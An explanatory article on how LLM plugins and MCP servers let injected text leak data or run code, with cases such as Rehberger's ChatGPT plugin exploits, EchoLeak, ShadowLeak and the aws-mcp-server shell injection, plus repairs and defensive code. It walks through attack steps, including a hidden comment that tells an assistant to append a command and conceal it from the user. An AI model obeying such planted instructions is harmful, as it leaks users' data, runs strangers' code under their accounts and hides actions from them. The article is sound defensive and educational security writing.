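# Remote code execution and session takeover through LLM plugins

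## What are LLM plugins, and what do code execution and session takeover mean here?

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a mailbox or start a program by itself. An LLM plugin is an add-on that lets the application around the model do things like search a user's mail, change a file in a code repository, control a browser, or run a command on a laptop. Vendors have shipped these add-ons since 2023 under several names (connectors, apps, skills, assistant extensions, MCP servers), and "plugin" is the general word for all of them.

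Plugins matter for security because they can let text written by other people influence actions taken with the user's authority. For example, anyone can email the user, and the model may read that email just before it instructs the plugin that handles the user's files. A flaw here may only leak a few records. In worse cases, an attacker can run programs of their choice on the victim's machine, which is remote code execution (RCE), or take control of the victim's AI session, which is session takeover.

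A developer might use an assistant with three plugins. The mail plugin can search her mailbox and send mail from it. The repository plugin can read and change the source code of her company's product. The command-line plugin runs commands on her laptop, as coding assistants do to compile and test programs. She asks the assistant to find the mail about the failing build, look for the cause in the repository and run the tests again.

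### The path of one request

She types this into the host, the application she talks to, such as ChatGPT or Claude. The host holds the conversation and the connections to plugins, and it assembles the text that the model will read (its context). This context includes her request, the vendor's instructions, earlier turns of the conversation and a description of each tool that her plugins offer. Plugin developers wrote those descriptions, so the model reads other people's text before it has fetched anything. In *Plugins*, its documentation for plugin developers, OpenAI forbids descriptions that manipulate how the model chooses between plugins.

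The model then writes a tool call, a structured request that names one plugin function and its arguments. In this case, the call is a mail search for "build failed". The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the open standard that hosts use to connect to plugin servers. In its specification, tools are "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and invoke them on its own based on its context.

A tool call is text and has no effect until the orchestrator, the software that turns the model's output into action, passes it to the mail plugin. The plugin contacts the mail service with a credential that the developer granted when she connected her mailbox, so the service handles the request as if she had made it. The plugin returns the mails to the orchestrator, which adds them to the context. The model reads them and writes its next tool call, perhaps a search of the repository. The loop repeats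 until the model writes an answer instead of a tool call.

| Step | Who supplies the data | Whose authority is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Developer types a request into the host | The developer | Her login at the host |
| Host assembles the context | The developer, the host's vendor, the plugins' makers | The host's |
| Model writes a tool call | The model, from everything in the context | None yet |
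| Orchestrator passes the call to a plugin | The model | The host's, within the developer's approval settings |
| Plugin contacts the mail service or repository, or runs a command | The model (the arguments) and the plugin's own code | The developer's: her credential at the service, or her user account on the laptop |
| Service returns a result | Whoever wrote the mail, file or web page | The developer's right to read it |
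| Orchestrator adds the result to the context | The same outside writer | None at once, but the next tool call can draw on all of hers |

Most of the problems start in the bottom row. A language model reads its context as one long sequence. Hosts mark which parts come from the user and which from a tool, and vendors train their models to give the user's words more weight, but nothing inside the model enforces that difference the way a well-written database query keeps a stored value from running as a command. If one of the mails contains a sentence addressed to the assistant, the model may follow it as if it came from the user. This attack, in which someone hides instructions in content that the model reads, is called indirect prompt injection.

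The official architecture of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives each plugin server its own client inside the host, keeps the full conversation with the host, and specifies that a server should not be able to "see into" other servers. This protects the developer's mail from a repository plugin that tries to read it. It protects much less against injected instructions, because the mail plugin's result enters the shared context and can influence the arguments the model writes for the command-line plugin.

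Users don't always approve each tool call or start each task themselves. The MCP specification recommends that a human should always be able to deny a tool call, but it doesn't prescribe an interface for this, and products let users relax the check. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* lists settings from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". OpenAI says the latter carries elevated risk and offers it only for some apps and accounts. ChatGPT can also start a task when a new Gmail message arrives or when someone acts on a GitHub pull request (a proposed change to a repository). In that case, the developer has written her instructions in advance, and an email from a stranger can trigger them. If an action needs approval, the task pauses until she reviews it.

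A plugin's server often cannot identify the user behind a request, because MCP does not inherently carry the user's identity from host to server, as the security consultant Christian Schneider notes in *Why MCP security is different*. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* calls an internet-facing server "a web API", open to any client that can send it requests. An attacker can therefore send requests straight to the server, bypassing the model, the host and any confirmation box the host would show.

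A plugin can run remotely, on its maker's servers, or locally, on the user's computer. A local plugin has the same privileges as the host's MCP client unless the host confines it, according to the Model Context Protocol (MCP)'s *Security Best Practices*. With the protocol's STDIO transport, the host starts a local plugin by running a configured command. Security researchers and the protocol's maintainers disagree about whether this design is a flaw.

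### From ChatGPT plugins to today's products

In 2023, OpenAI launched the first widely used plugin system, which let outside companies offer plugins inside ChatGPT. It lasted about a year. From March 19, 2024, users could not install new plugins or start new plugin conversations, and they could continue existing ones only until April 9, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on OpenAI's developer forum. OpenAI replaced plugins with custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that anyone could set up for a particular purpose without writing code. It claimed that GPTs had "full feature parity" with plugins, in a statement quoted in Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins*.

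OpenAI is also retiring custom GPTs. Its *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* gives October 26, 2026 as the end of new GPT creation in affected Enterprise workspaces and December 11, 2026 as the standard retirement date, with an extension to February 11, 2027 for some government and deferred customers. OpenAI is helping GPT creators move to plugins.

The word came back by a roundabout route. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 as a tool for a single user on a single machine, and it has since become the de facto standard for connecting AI agents to business tools, as SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* recounts. OpenAI presented "apps" for ChatGPT in 2025 and, in OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025), opened submissions that December. In July 2026 it renamed its App Directory the Plugin Directory, according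 to a timeline by Timms (2026), in *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?*

OpenAI and Anthropic now both use "plugin" to mean a bundle of components. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, a plugin may contain skills (written instructions for a kind of task), apps (which connect ChatGPT to a service such as Slack), templates from which administrators configure apps, and extensions to the interface. A Claude plugin packages skills, MCP connectors, commands and agents. Anthropic offers plugins in its chat application, its workspace product Cowork and its coding assistant Claude Code.

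A plugin in this modern sense may not connect to anything. Some consist only of skills, which still matter for security because they are text that someone else wrote and the model follows. Others go further than 2023 plugins did, because in Cowork and Claude Code, parts of a plugin can run commands or whole programs on the user's computer. Anthropic scans every version of the plugins in its directory and has a person review each new listing, but that review does not cover plugins that the user uploads or adds from a web address.

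### Remote code execution

RCE means that a remote attacker runs commands or programs of their choice on the victim's machine or server. In the example, a stranger sends the developer an email with hidden instructions, the model writes a tool call to the command-line plugin, and her laptop downloads and runs the stranger's program.

The plugin is doing its job when it runs commands the developer asked for. It is RCE when an attacker chooses the command. This can happen without the model's involvement. If the mail plugin builds a system command from a search term without checking it, anyone who can supply the search term may be able to add their own command. Security engineers call the component where untrusted input does its harm a sink. It can be a shell (the program that interprets typed commands), a database, a template engine, or a browser page.

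The harm from RCE depends on what the running code can reach. On a developer's laptop, it can normally read whatever the developer's user account can read, including saved passwords and keys. On a plugin maker's server, it may reach the data of many customers. In an isolated virtual machine, such as the one Claude works in for Anthropic's Cowork, it may reach little beyond the current task.

### Tokens, account takeover and session control

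The credential in most plugin connections is an OAuth token. OAuth is a standard that lets one service act for a user at another without learning the user's password. When the developer connects her mailbox, the host sends her browser to the mail provider's sign-in page. She signs in and sees a consent screen listing the permissions the plugin requests, which OAuth calls scopes. Reading mail may be one scope and sending it another. If she agrees, the provider returns a short-lived code, which the plugin or host exchanges for an access token. It may also get a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens without asking her again. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026), a commentary on the newest version of the protocol, notes that refresh tokens are particularly important for agents, whose tasks can continue long after the user has left.

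An ordinary access token works for anyone who presents it, so services limit what each token can do and where it can be used. Scopes limit the actions it allows. The audience field limits where it can be used by naming the server for which the provider issued it, and MCP forbids servers from accepting tokens that were not issued for them.

In an account takeover, the attacker holds a token, cookie or login that the service accepts as the victim's. If a flawed plugin lets someone copy the developer's repository token, that person can read and change her code from their own computer, even when the assistant is off, until the token is revoked.

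Session control requires no such theft. The attacker's instructions steer the assistant inside the victim's own session, so every request reaches the mail service or the repository from the usual host with a valid token. For example, hidden text in an email can cause the assistant to search the mailbox for invoices and forward them to a stranger. Revoking the token would stop the forwarding, but the hidden text would remain in the mailbox and could steer the assistant again when the developer reconnects it. Current MCP has no protocol-level sessions, so "session" here loosely means the user's running conversation and the plugins attached to it, both of which the attacker controls.

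The assistant in that case is a confused deputy, which is a program with legitimate authority that someone lacking that authority gets to act on their behalf. The term is older than language models and also applies to ordinary software. An MCP server can become a confused deputy if it acts with broad rights of its own without identifying which user a request comes from.

Narrow permissions help against all of this if they limit what the plugin itself can do. OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives the example of a developer who needs an agent to read documents in a repository and picks a ready-made extension that can also modify and delete them. Changing ChatGPT's approval setting would not remove those abilities because, according to OpenAI, the setting only changes when ChatGPT asks before using access the app already has.

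### How the industry labels these flaws

When a researcher reports a flaw in a product, it may receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, a public identifier with a year and a serial number. Most advisories also rate the flaw's severity from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Scores from 7.0 count as high and from 9.0 as critical. A flaw scores higher if an attacker can exploit it over a network, needs no account and needs no action from the victim, and if it does more damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The score measures severity rather than the likelihood of an attack, so attackers may never exploit a flaw that scores 9.8. CVE numbers are an incomplete record of plugin flaws, because a company that runs a hosted assistant can fix it on its own servers without requesting a number.

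OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of web application risks, gave plugins their own category in its first ranking for LLM applications, the 2023–24 edition. OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM07*, "Insecure Plugin Design", traces the risk to plugin developers, who tend to accept free text from the model without checking its type or content and to assume that anything the model sends came from the user. The examples include a plugin that takes all its parameters in a single text field and one that takes raw database statements. The possible harm goes "up to and including remote code execution". In one scenario, which is close to the developer's set-up, an attacker uses indirect prompt injection against a code management plugin to transfer ownership of the user's repositories and lock the user out. The attacker never obtains a token, but the user's loss continues after the session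 ends. The proposed fixes are mostly standard web development practices (strict typed parameters, least privilege and proper authorization), plus manual confirmation for sensitive actions.

The category no longer has its own entry. The 2025 edition covered plugins whose functions are too open-ended under Excessive Agency, which applies to systems with more functions, permissions or autonomy than their task requires. The 2026 edition has no plugin entry either, according to the full list in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Prompt injection is first, sensitive information disclosure second and excessive agency third, followed by supply chain risks. The supply chain entry names plugins among the components that can bring a vulnerability into a product, according to Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*. Improper output handling, the entry that best fits a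 plugin that passes the model's text unchecked to a shell, is last.

So the old risk is now spread over several headings, and its most dangerous form falls under the lowest-ranked one. That placement deserves some caution because the ranking is largely a summary of expert opinion. According to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, a community vote counts for 75% of the ranking and a record of 7,714 incidents for 25%. The incidents do seem to support the rise of excessive agency from sixth place to third. In the announcement by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls excessive agency the risk on which expert opinion and the incident record agree most clearly, though his company sells protection for AI agents.

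## How does a plugin that leaks data become one that an attacker controls?

OWASP lists data disclosure and excessive agency as separate risks, but one hidden instruction can cause both. How far an attack gets depends mostly on what the user has connected to the assistant. The table divides the path from a leak to full control into five stages.

| Stage | Capability it needs | Control that would stop it |
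|---|---|---|
| The attacker's text enters the context | A plugin that reads content outsiders can write, such as mail or web pages | Keep outside content out of tasks that use private data |
| The assistant reads private data | Access to mail, files or earlier conversations | Limit reading to what the task needs |
| The data leaves | Any request or message that reaches an outside server | Block web addresses that the model composed itself |
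| The assistant acts with the user's authority | A tool that sends, changes, shares or deletes | Read-only permissions, or a confirmation that the model cannot give |
| Code runs, or the attacker's control persists | A tool that runs commands, or storage that the assistant reads again later | An isolated machine without valuable credentials; user review of what the assistant stores |

An attack can skip stages. For example, instructions on a web page might make an assistant delete files without first reading anything private. But all of these attacks need the attacker's text in the assistant's context, which is the hardest part to prevent. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, doesn't expect a one-time fix. The later stages depend on permissions and product design, which are easier to change.

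A leak needs only the first three stages. The programmer Simon Willison calls that combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Willison (2025) says he has seen the same kind of theft in a dozen products. Removing any one of the three prevents the leak, but an assistant without private data can still do damage if it can act.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) divides these attacks differently. It models them on malware campaigns, with steps for initial access, privilege escalation, persistence, spread to other systems and the attacker's final objective. Data theft is one possible final objective in that model, but it comes earlier in the table because stealing data takes fewer capabilities than acting for the user.

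### Leaks through images that load by themselves

In 2023, an attacker could get data out of ChatGPT even if it had no tool for sending data. When ChatGPT put an image in a reply, it wrote the image's web address, and the user's browser fetched the image from there. The server that receives such a request can record the whole address, including any extra text at the end. If injected instructions made the model write an address on the attacker's server with private text at the end, the browser sent that text to the attacker when it tried to load the image, without the user clicking anything.

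The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this with ChatGPT's first plugins. In *ChatGPT Plugins*, he describes a web page that made ChatGPT summarise the conversation and put the summary into an image address. His server received a phrase that the user had typed earlier. Another researcher, Roman Samoilenko, had found the image problem a few days before him.

Rehberger reported the flaw to OpenAI on April 9, 2023. OpenAI eventually told him that it was a feature and no changes were planned. Microsoft's Bing Chat had the same flaw, and Microsoft fixed it that May with a content security policy, a list of the places a browser may load a page's content from. OpenAI added a check on image addresses in December 2023. Rehberger tested the check and reported in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, on his blog Embrace The Red, that it covered the web version but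 not the iPhone app. He could also still leak text one character at a time by giving each character its own image address. The check let through nine of the 36 addresses he tried.

He reported further ways around the check in October 2024. By the time he published one of them in 2025, a successful attack could also expose the user's old conversations, as he explains in Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*. OpenAI tightened the check around August 2025.

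Under the current rule, described in OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), ChatGPT automatically loads an address only if an independent crawler has already found that exact address on the public web. An address that ends in someone's private text would not be in the crawler's index, so ChatGPT looks for another site or warns the user. This test is much better than checking the site's reputation, but it leaves a small gap. An attacker can publish one page per letter, wait for the crawler to index them all, and have the model visit them in the order that spells out the data. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* reports that OpenAI acknowledges this trick. The rule also doesn't stop injected instructions from making the model use any other tool in the session.

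### A web page that calls a second plugin

Rehberger found that a web page could make ChatGPT use other plugins too. In his first example, text on a page made ChatGPT search for flights through the Expedia plugin, although the user had only asked it to read the page. He called this cross-plugin request forgery, after cross-site request forgery, an attack in which a web page makes the visitor's browser send commands to another site on the visitor's behalf.

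A flight search is harmless, so he looked for a more powerful plugin. Zapier's gave ChatGPT access to a user's mail and many other services. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* sets out the attack:

1. The victim asks ChatGPT to open the attacker's page, using a browsing plugin called WebPilot.
2. The page's instructions make ChatGPT fetch the victim's latest email through Zapier and summarise it in 20 words.
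3. ChatGPT adds the summary to an address on the attacker's server.
4. ChatGPT opens that address with WebPilot, and the attacker reads the summary in the server's records.

On May 19, Willison (2023) linked to the demonstration and called it the first working attack he had seen that stole private data through ChatGPT plugins.

Neither plugin malfunctioned. Zapier received a properly authorised request and could not detect that a stranger's web page had prompted it, which makes ChatGPT a confused deputy. Zapier responded by requiring confirmation for such requests that only the authenticated user can give. A plain confirmation link would not have been enough, because the attacker could have instructed ChatGPT to open it.

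Rehberger then showed an attack that changed settings in a user's account. In Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, he counts 51 plugins, out of 445, that used OAuth and therefore probably acted in the user's name. One of them, Chat with Code, worked on the user's GitHub account. His test page made ChatGPT use it to switch all of the user's private repositories to public. Anyone could then copy the code from GitHub, so the attacker needed no image or browsing plugin to get it out. Rehberger writes that other plugins he sampled let an attacker run code on remote machines, but he demonstrates only the GitHub case.

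OpenAI's rules already required plugins to ask the user before taking an action. OpenAI removed Chat with Code for breaking that rule, soon after a Reddit user complained that ChatGPT had posted an issue on GitHub by itself. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* reports that other plugins stayed vulnerable until OpenAI shut down the whole system in April 2024. If the rule covered only actions that change something, even strict enforcement would not have prevented email theft, because an attacker only needed ChatGPT to read an email and open a web page, and neither changes anything.

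### Did a document hijack a Gemini session?

In March 2024, the security company HiddenLayer tested Gemini Advanced, the paid version of Google's assistant, with an extension that let it read files in Google Drive. The researchers put instructions in their own, otherwise blank document and asked Gemini what it contained. Gemini responded with a request for the document's password. The document had none, so any text would do, and when they typed something, Gemini returned a short poem that claimed to have stolen the password.

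The poem was false, because the text never left the conversation. HiddenLayer's *New Google Gemini Vulnerability Enabling Profound Misuse* (2024) suggests that a real attacker could send the password out in a web address, and that someone could share such a document without the victim's knowledge and gain "full control" over the victim's interactions with the model. HiddenLayer had not tested either scenario. In SC Media's *Google Gemini bugs enable prompt leaks, injection via Workspace plugin*, Google said it had no evidence of attackers using the flaws to harm Gemini users. Google has also described a filter that removes suspicious links from Gemini's replies, which would make it harder to send the password out.

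HiddenLayer did test the sharing step later that year. Martin and Yeung (2024), in *New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability Enabling Phishing & Content Manipulation*, shared a document from one account with another and changed Gemini's summary in the second account. In a separate test, an email they sent to themselves made Gemini warn the user of a stolen password and direct them to a fake Google address. Google marked their reports "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)".

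SC Media's *LLM plugin vulnerabilities highlight growing threat to AI ecosystems* describes the March finding as a "hijacked session" that an attacker could use for phishing, data theft or impersonation. The phishing claim is fair, because the document determined what Gemini wrote, and a user who trusts Gemini might well type in a real password. The rest goes beyond the evidence, since no data left and Gemini did nothing in the user's account. The document controlled a short piece of conversation but no tool that could change or send anything.

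In Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini*, Rehberger sent an email containing an instruction that took effect only when the user made their next request. Gemini then searched the user's Drive for a document the attacker had chosen and printed its contents in the chat. The attacker had picked the tool call, but the call could only read data, and the text stayed in the conversation. Nassi, Cohen and Yair went further with 14 attacks on Gemini assistants through emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. In one, the assistant streamed video of the user without their approval.

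### EchoLeak

EchoLeak is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's mail, files and Teams chats. Aim Labs, a security research group, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published it as CVE-2025-32711 on June 11.

The EchoLeak attack began with an ordinary email from outside the company. The attackers wrote its instructions as if they were for the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and Microsoft's classifier for catching injected instructions let the email through. They repeated the instructions under headings on common office topics, such as onboarding and leave, so that Copilot would find the email relevant to many questions. When an employee asked one of those questions, Copilot retrieved the email, picked out the most sensitive information in its context and wrote it into an image address (Ravia,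 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*).

Microsoft had two more defences against this kind of leak. Copilot removed outside links from its replies, but the filter missed some less common ways of writing a link or image. A content security policy stopped the browser from loading images from unknown sites, but it allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address given to it. The browser contacted Teams, which passed the data to the attacker.

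People call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to follow a link or load anything by hand, though they did have to ask Copilot a question. The case study *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) assumes an employee who uses Copilot at least occasionally during normal work.

The attack stopped at disclosure because Copilot had no suitable tool for doing more. It could read whatever the employee could read, but Reddy and Gujral note that it could not send email on its own. The only outbound request was for an image, and a browser won't run code sent back in place of one. The demonstration shows only stolen information, although Ravia claims a "complete compromise" of Copilot's data integrity. The CVE record reproduced by GCVE (2025) classifies the flaw as an information disclosure vulnerability. Microsoft scored it 9.3 and rated its impact on integrity as low, while the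 US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 with no impact on integrity. The record lists no known exploitation.

A stricter browser policy would have stopped EchoLeak from sending data out, but it would not help when the assistant's own server makes the request, as in ShadowLeak. This attack targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when users connected it to Gmail. A hidden instruction in an email made the research agent look for sensitive messages and send the data in a request to the attacker's address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the victim's employer might see nothing unusual on the victim's computer, because the request came from the service itself. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August.

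### From a leak to control

A data leak lets an attacker take control only if the same session also has a tool that can write data or execute code, or if the leaked data is itself a credential.

The GitHub attack met the condition on tools because Chat with Code could change a repository's settings. EchoLeak did not meet it, even though it exposed far more. A tool meets the condition if it can send, edit, share or run something. A memory feature also meets it, because the assistant rereads its memory in later conversations. Tenable's *HackedGPT* lists persistence among the attack techniques its researchers found in ChatGPT. Some tools can also do more than their descriptions suggest, such as a search plugin that passes its arguments unchecked to a shell.

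A leaked credential gives an attacker control even if every tool in the session is read-only. Thacker (2023) gives a simplified example, which he says doesn't work as written, in which a web page has ChatGPT find an email containing a password reset token and send the token to the attacker. If the token is still valid and the service requires no second proof of identity, the attacker can set a new password and log in without the assistant. Mailboxes are especially risky because so many services send login codes and reset links there.

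The developer from the earlier example has both problems. Suppose a stranger sent the mail that her assistant finds about the failing build, and hid instructions in it. If the assistant could only search her mail and had no way to send data out, the stranger could do little more than distort its answer. If the host also loaded images from any address, the stranger could receive parts of her mailbox, perhaps including a reset link for her company's systems.

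But her mail plugin can send mail, so the stranger doesn't need an image. Her other two plugins can start programs on her laptop and change source code that other people will later run.

These tools are more dangerous together. The tests she asked the assistant to rerun are programs stored in the repository. If the stranger's instructions make the assistant edit one of them, the test run will execute the stranger's code, and a confirmation box would show her the command she expects. The assistant only needs to search her mail, read the repository and run the tests for this task, so taking away its permission to send mail and change code would remove the easiest routes to control. Running the tests on an isolated machine without her passwords would limit the damage if the stranger found another route.

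## How can text that a model reads end up as code running on a machine?

The stranger in the last example needed an assistant that could edit source code and run tests, but many attackers need less. If a plugin handles the model's output carelessly, a stranger's text can become running code even when the user only asked for a list of files or the answer to a sum.

Security engineers describe this kind of flaw as a path from a source to a sink. A source is any place where outsiders can put text, such as a file in a public repository, a web page or the chat box of a company's website. With LLM plugins, the path runs through the model:

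1. The outsider's text enters the model's context.
2. The model writes something that this text has influenced. It may be an argument in a tool call, a piece of Python or an ordinary reply.
3. The orchestrator, or the framework that the developers built the application with, passes the model's output to another component.
4. That component treats part of the output as instructions and carries them out.

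The flaw is usually in the last step, where another component handles the model's output. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) traces this path through eight kinds of web application flaw and concludes that the model rarely creates the vulnerability. Instead, the model lets an attacker reach a component that would have been unsafe with any untrusted input.

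The choice of model still affects how often an attack works. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a ticket website whose assistant would fetch any web address, then tried to make seven models request internal addresses. This was much easier with some models than with others. A more resistant model makes the attack less likely to succeed, but the unsafe component remains, and an attacker who finds a better wording could still exploit it.

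The same path can lead to very different sinks, and each needs its own repair.

| Case | What the model writes | Sink | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud management plugin (2025) | A command for the cloud provider's program | A shell | Start the program directly, with a list of arguments |
| Calculator in a developer framework (2023) | Python code for a sum | A Python interpreter | Use an evaluator that accepts only arithmetic |
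| Application that formats the model's replies (2025) | A reply | A template engine | Keep the template fixed and insert the reply as data |
| Coding assistant (2025) | A change to a project file | The assistant's own settings | Keep the assistant from changing its permissions |

### A shell command built from a string

The plugin aws-mcp-server lets an assistant manage a customer's Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud account by running AWS's command-line program. Its main tool takes a complete command as one piece of text. In April 2025, the security company Snyk reported to the plugin's maintainer that this tool would also run commands unrelated to AWS.

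Snyk's *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025) reports that the server checked that the command started with the name of the AWS program and didn't directly call certain critical services. But the server then ran the command through a shell, according to a copy of the project's documentation in MagicSlides' *AWS Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*. In a shell, several characters end one command and begin another, so a line could start with a valid AWS command, pass the check, and continue with any command the attacker chose.

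Snyk first confirmed the flaw with a debugging tool, which is not much of an attack, because anyone who can use a debugger on the machine can already run commands there. The plugin normally runs on the user's own computer, where a stranger can't reach it over the internet. Snyk reached it through Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant:

1. The attacker publishes a repository. A comment in one of its files contains instructions for the assistant, encoded so that a person skimming the file won't understand them.
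2. A developer downloads the repository and refers to that file by name in a request to the assistant, so Cursor adds the file to the context.
3. The model decodes the comment. It tells the model to add an extra command whenever it uses the AWS tool, and to hide this from the user.
4. The developer asks for a list of her storage buckets (the containers in which AWS keeps files). The model writes the correct AWS command and puts the attacker's command after it.
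5. Cursor shows her the tool call and asks for approval. It begins the way she expects, so she approves it.
6. The server checks the beginning of the line and hands the whole line to the shell, which runs both commands under her user account.

Snyk's extra command only displayed the name of the user account. A real attacker could have used one that copied the user's keys or installed a program.

The demonstrated attack worked only if the developer named the poisoned file and approved the tool call. Both are common, but Snyk reports no success rate. Downloading the repository or asking a vague question about it was not enough. NVD's *CVE-2025-5277 Detail*, the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, lists a severity of 9.4 out of 10. Snyk assigned that score, and the database's analysts have not added their own.

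The project's documentation assumed that the person using the assistant was the same trusted person who had set up the server. That was true here, but a stranger still wrote part of the command. The documentation also told users to give the server minimal AWS permissions, so that a manipulated command could do little harm. This is good advice for commands that AWS carries out, but AWS permissions don't stop a second command that runs on the developer's laptop from reading her files.

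The repair is to avoid the shell. The Python below shows the general method for a plugin that only needs to inspect storage buckets (it is an illustration, not the project's own code):

```python
import re
import subprocess

ALLOWED = {"list-objects-v2", "get-bucket-location"}

def inspect_bucket(action, bucket):
    if action not in ALLOWED:
        raise ValueError("action not allowed")
    if not re.fullmatch(r"[a-z0-9][a-z0-9.-]{1,61}[a-z0-9]", bucket):
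        raise ValueError("invalid bucket name")
    return subprocess.run(
        ["aws", "s3api", action, "--bucket", bucket],
        shell=False, capture_output=True, text=True,
        timeout=30, check=True,
    ).stdout
```

The model can no longer write a whole command. It can only choose one of two permitted actions and supply a bucket name. The operating system receives the program's name and its arguments as separate items, so a character that would start a new command in a shell is treated as part of the name. The pattern for bucket names also rejects names that begin with a hyphen, which the AWS program might otherwise read as options. Injected text can still make the model inspect the wrong bucket, so the AWS permissions need to be narrow as well.

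The maintainer, alexei-led, fixed part of the flaw within two days, then fixed some remaining vulnerable code after Snyk pointed it out. GCVE lists versions before 1.3.0 as affected. A copy of the project's later code on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, splits the command into arguments and starts the program without a shell. *AWS Model Context Protocol Server*, by the maintainer, also describes a sandbox that uses the operating system to restrict which files a command can touch. It permits network access for AWS requests and can permit reading the user's AWS configuration, so it would protect the rest of the laptop better than the AWS account.

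Other plugins have had the same flaw. Snyk describes an MCP server that looked up JavaScript packages by inserting the package's name into a shell command. Snyk's disclosure about aws-mcp-server also describes an attack on markdownify-mcp, a plugin that converts web pages and files to a simple text format. Text on a web page caused an assistant to open a private file with markdownify-mcp and send the contents to the attacker through a second plugin. The injected text took much the same path as in Cursor, but the plugin's tool could only read files, so the attacker obtained data but could not run code.

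### Code that the framework asks the model to write

The shell in aws-mcp-server was a convenience that its author could remove without losing the plugin's main function. Some applications, however, run model-written code on purpose.

LangChain is an open-source library for building applications around language models. In early 2023, it included a ready-made component, or chain, called llm_math that answered mathematical questions. The chain inserted the user's question into a prompt instructing the model to write Python for the calculation, then ran the Python and returned the result. NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* describes how an attacker can abuse this. Instead of a mathematical question, the attacker types an instruction to repeat some given code exactly. The model repeats the code, and the chain runs it.

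Unlike the attack on Cursor, this one targets the operator of a website. The attacker is an ordinary user of the site and can run code on its server without hiding text in a file or email. LangChain's users had relied on the prompt to keep the model to mathematics, but a prompt is only more text in the context, so in practice anyone who could type a question could choose what the Python interpreter ran.

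Several people independently found the flaw in LangChain's llm_math chain. The first public report reached LangChain on January 30, 2023, and two more followed in February. NVIDIA requested a CVE number at the end of March because the flaw was severe and LangChain had not mitigated it quickly. The flaw became CVE-2023-29374, with a severity score of 9.8. NVIDIA also found a chain that would fetch web addresses an attacker chose, from inside the network of the company running it, and another that would run an attacker's database commands. LangChain blocked the llm_math exploit in version 0.0.141 and later removed all three chains from its core library.

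NVIDIA's tests used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that is now very old, and newer models refuse crude instructions more often. But newer models still read instructions and data as one text, so the explanation for the attack still applies. NVIDIA recommends treating everything a model writes as potentially malicious, and limiting each call to an outside service to the privileges of the least privileged person whose text is in the prompt.

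That last rule would limit the assistant of the developer with the failing build to the rights of the stranger whose email it had just read. This would stop the attack, but it would also keep the assistant from doing the task she wanted done. There was an easier option for llm_math, because a calculator doesn't need a general programming language. An evaluator that accepts only numbers and arithmetic would have answered the same questions.

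*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 flaw in Langroid, another framework, that follows the same pattern as LangChain's old chains. The model filled in a field with an expression for pandas, a Python library for data analysis, and pandas evaluated whatever the field contained. An attacker who influenced that field might run commands on the machine. The paper also lists a flaw in vLLM, a program for running models, in the part that reads the model's tool calls. There, the unsafe step happens before any plugin receives the call.

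### A reply used as a template

Developers who run model-written Python know that they are running code, but developers who use a template engine may think they are only formatting text when the engine can also run code.

Websites use template engines to produce pages that differ in a few places. The developer writes a template, such as a letter with a gap for the customer's name, and the engine fills the gap. Some engines, like Jinja2, a popular one for Python, also evaluate expressions inside the template. This is safe as long as the developer writes the template, but if an outsider writes it, an expression can sometimes reach parts of Python that run operating system commands.

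*Make Agent Defeat Agent*, the AgentFuzz study that Fengyu Liu and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2025, documents a case in which an LLM application ran a model's text as code. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian retell the case. The application passed the model's reply to the Jinja2 template engine as the template itself. An attacker asked the model to include a template expression in its reply, and the model only had to write that text. Jinja2 then evaluated the expression, and the server ran a command.

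How far such an attack gets depends on the engine, the objects the template can reach and any sandbox around it. In every case, the developer can repair the flaw by writing a fixed template with a placeholder for the reply and passing the reply in as a value. Jinja2 then prints any expression in the reply as plain text. Checking the user's message for template syntax would be a poor substitute, because the user can describe the expression in words and have the model write it.

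### Settings that the assistant can change

In the cases so far, a component wrongly treated text as code, but in a flaw in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, every component worked as designed.

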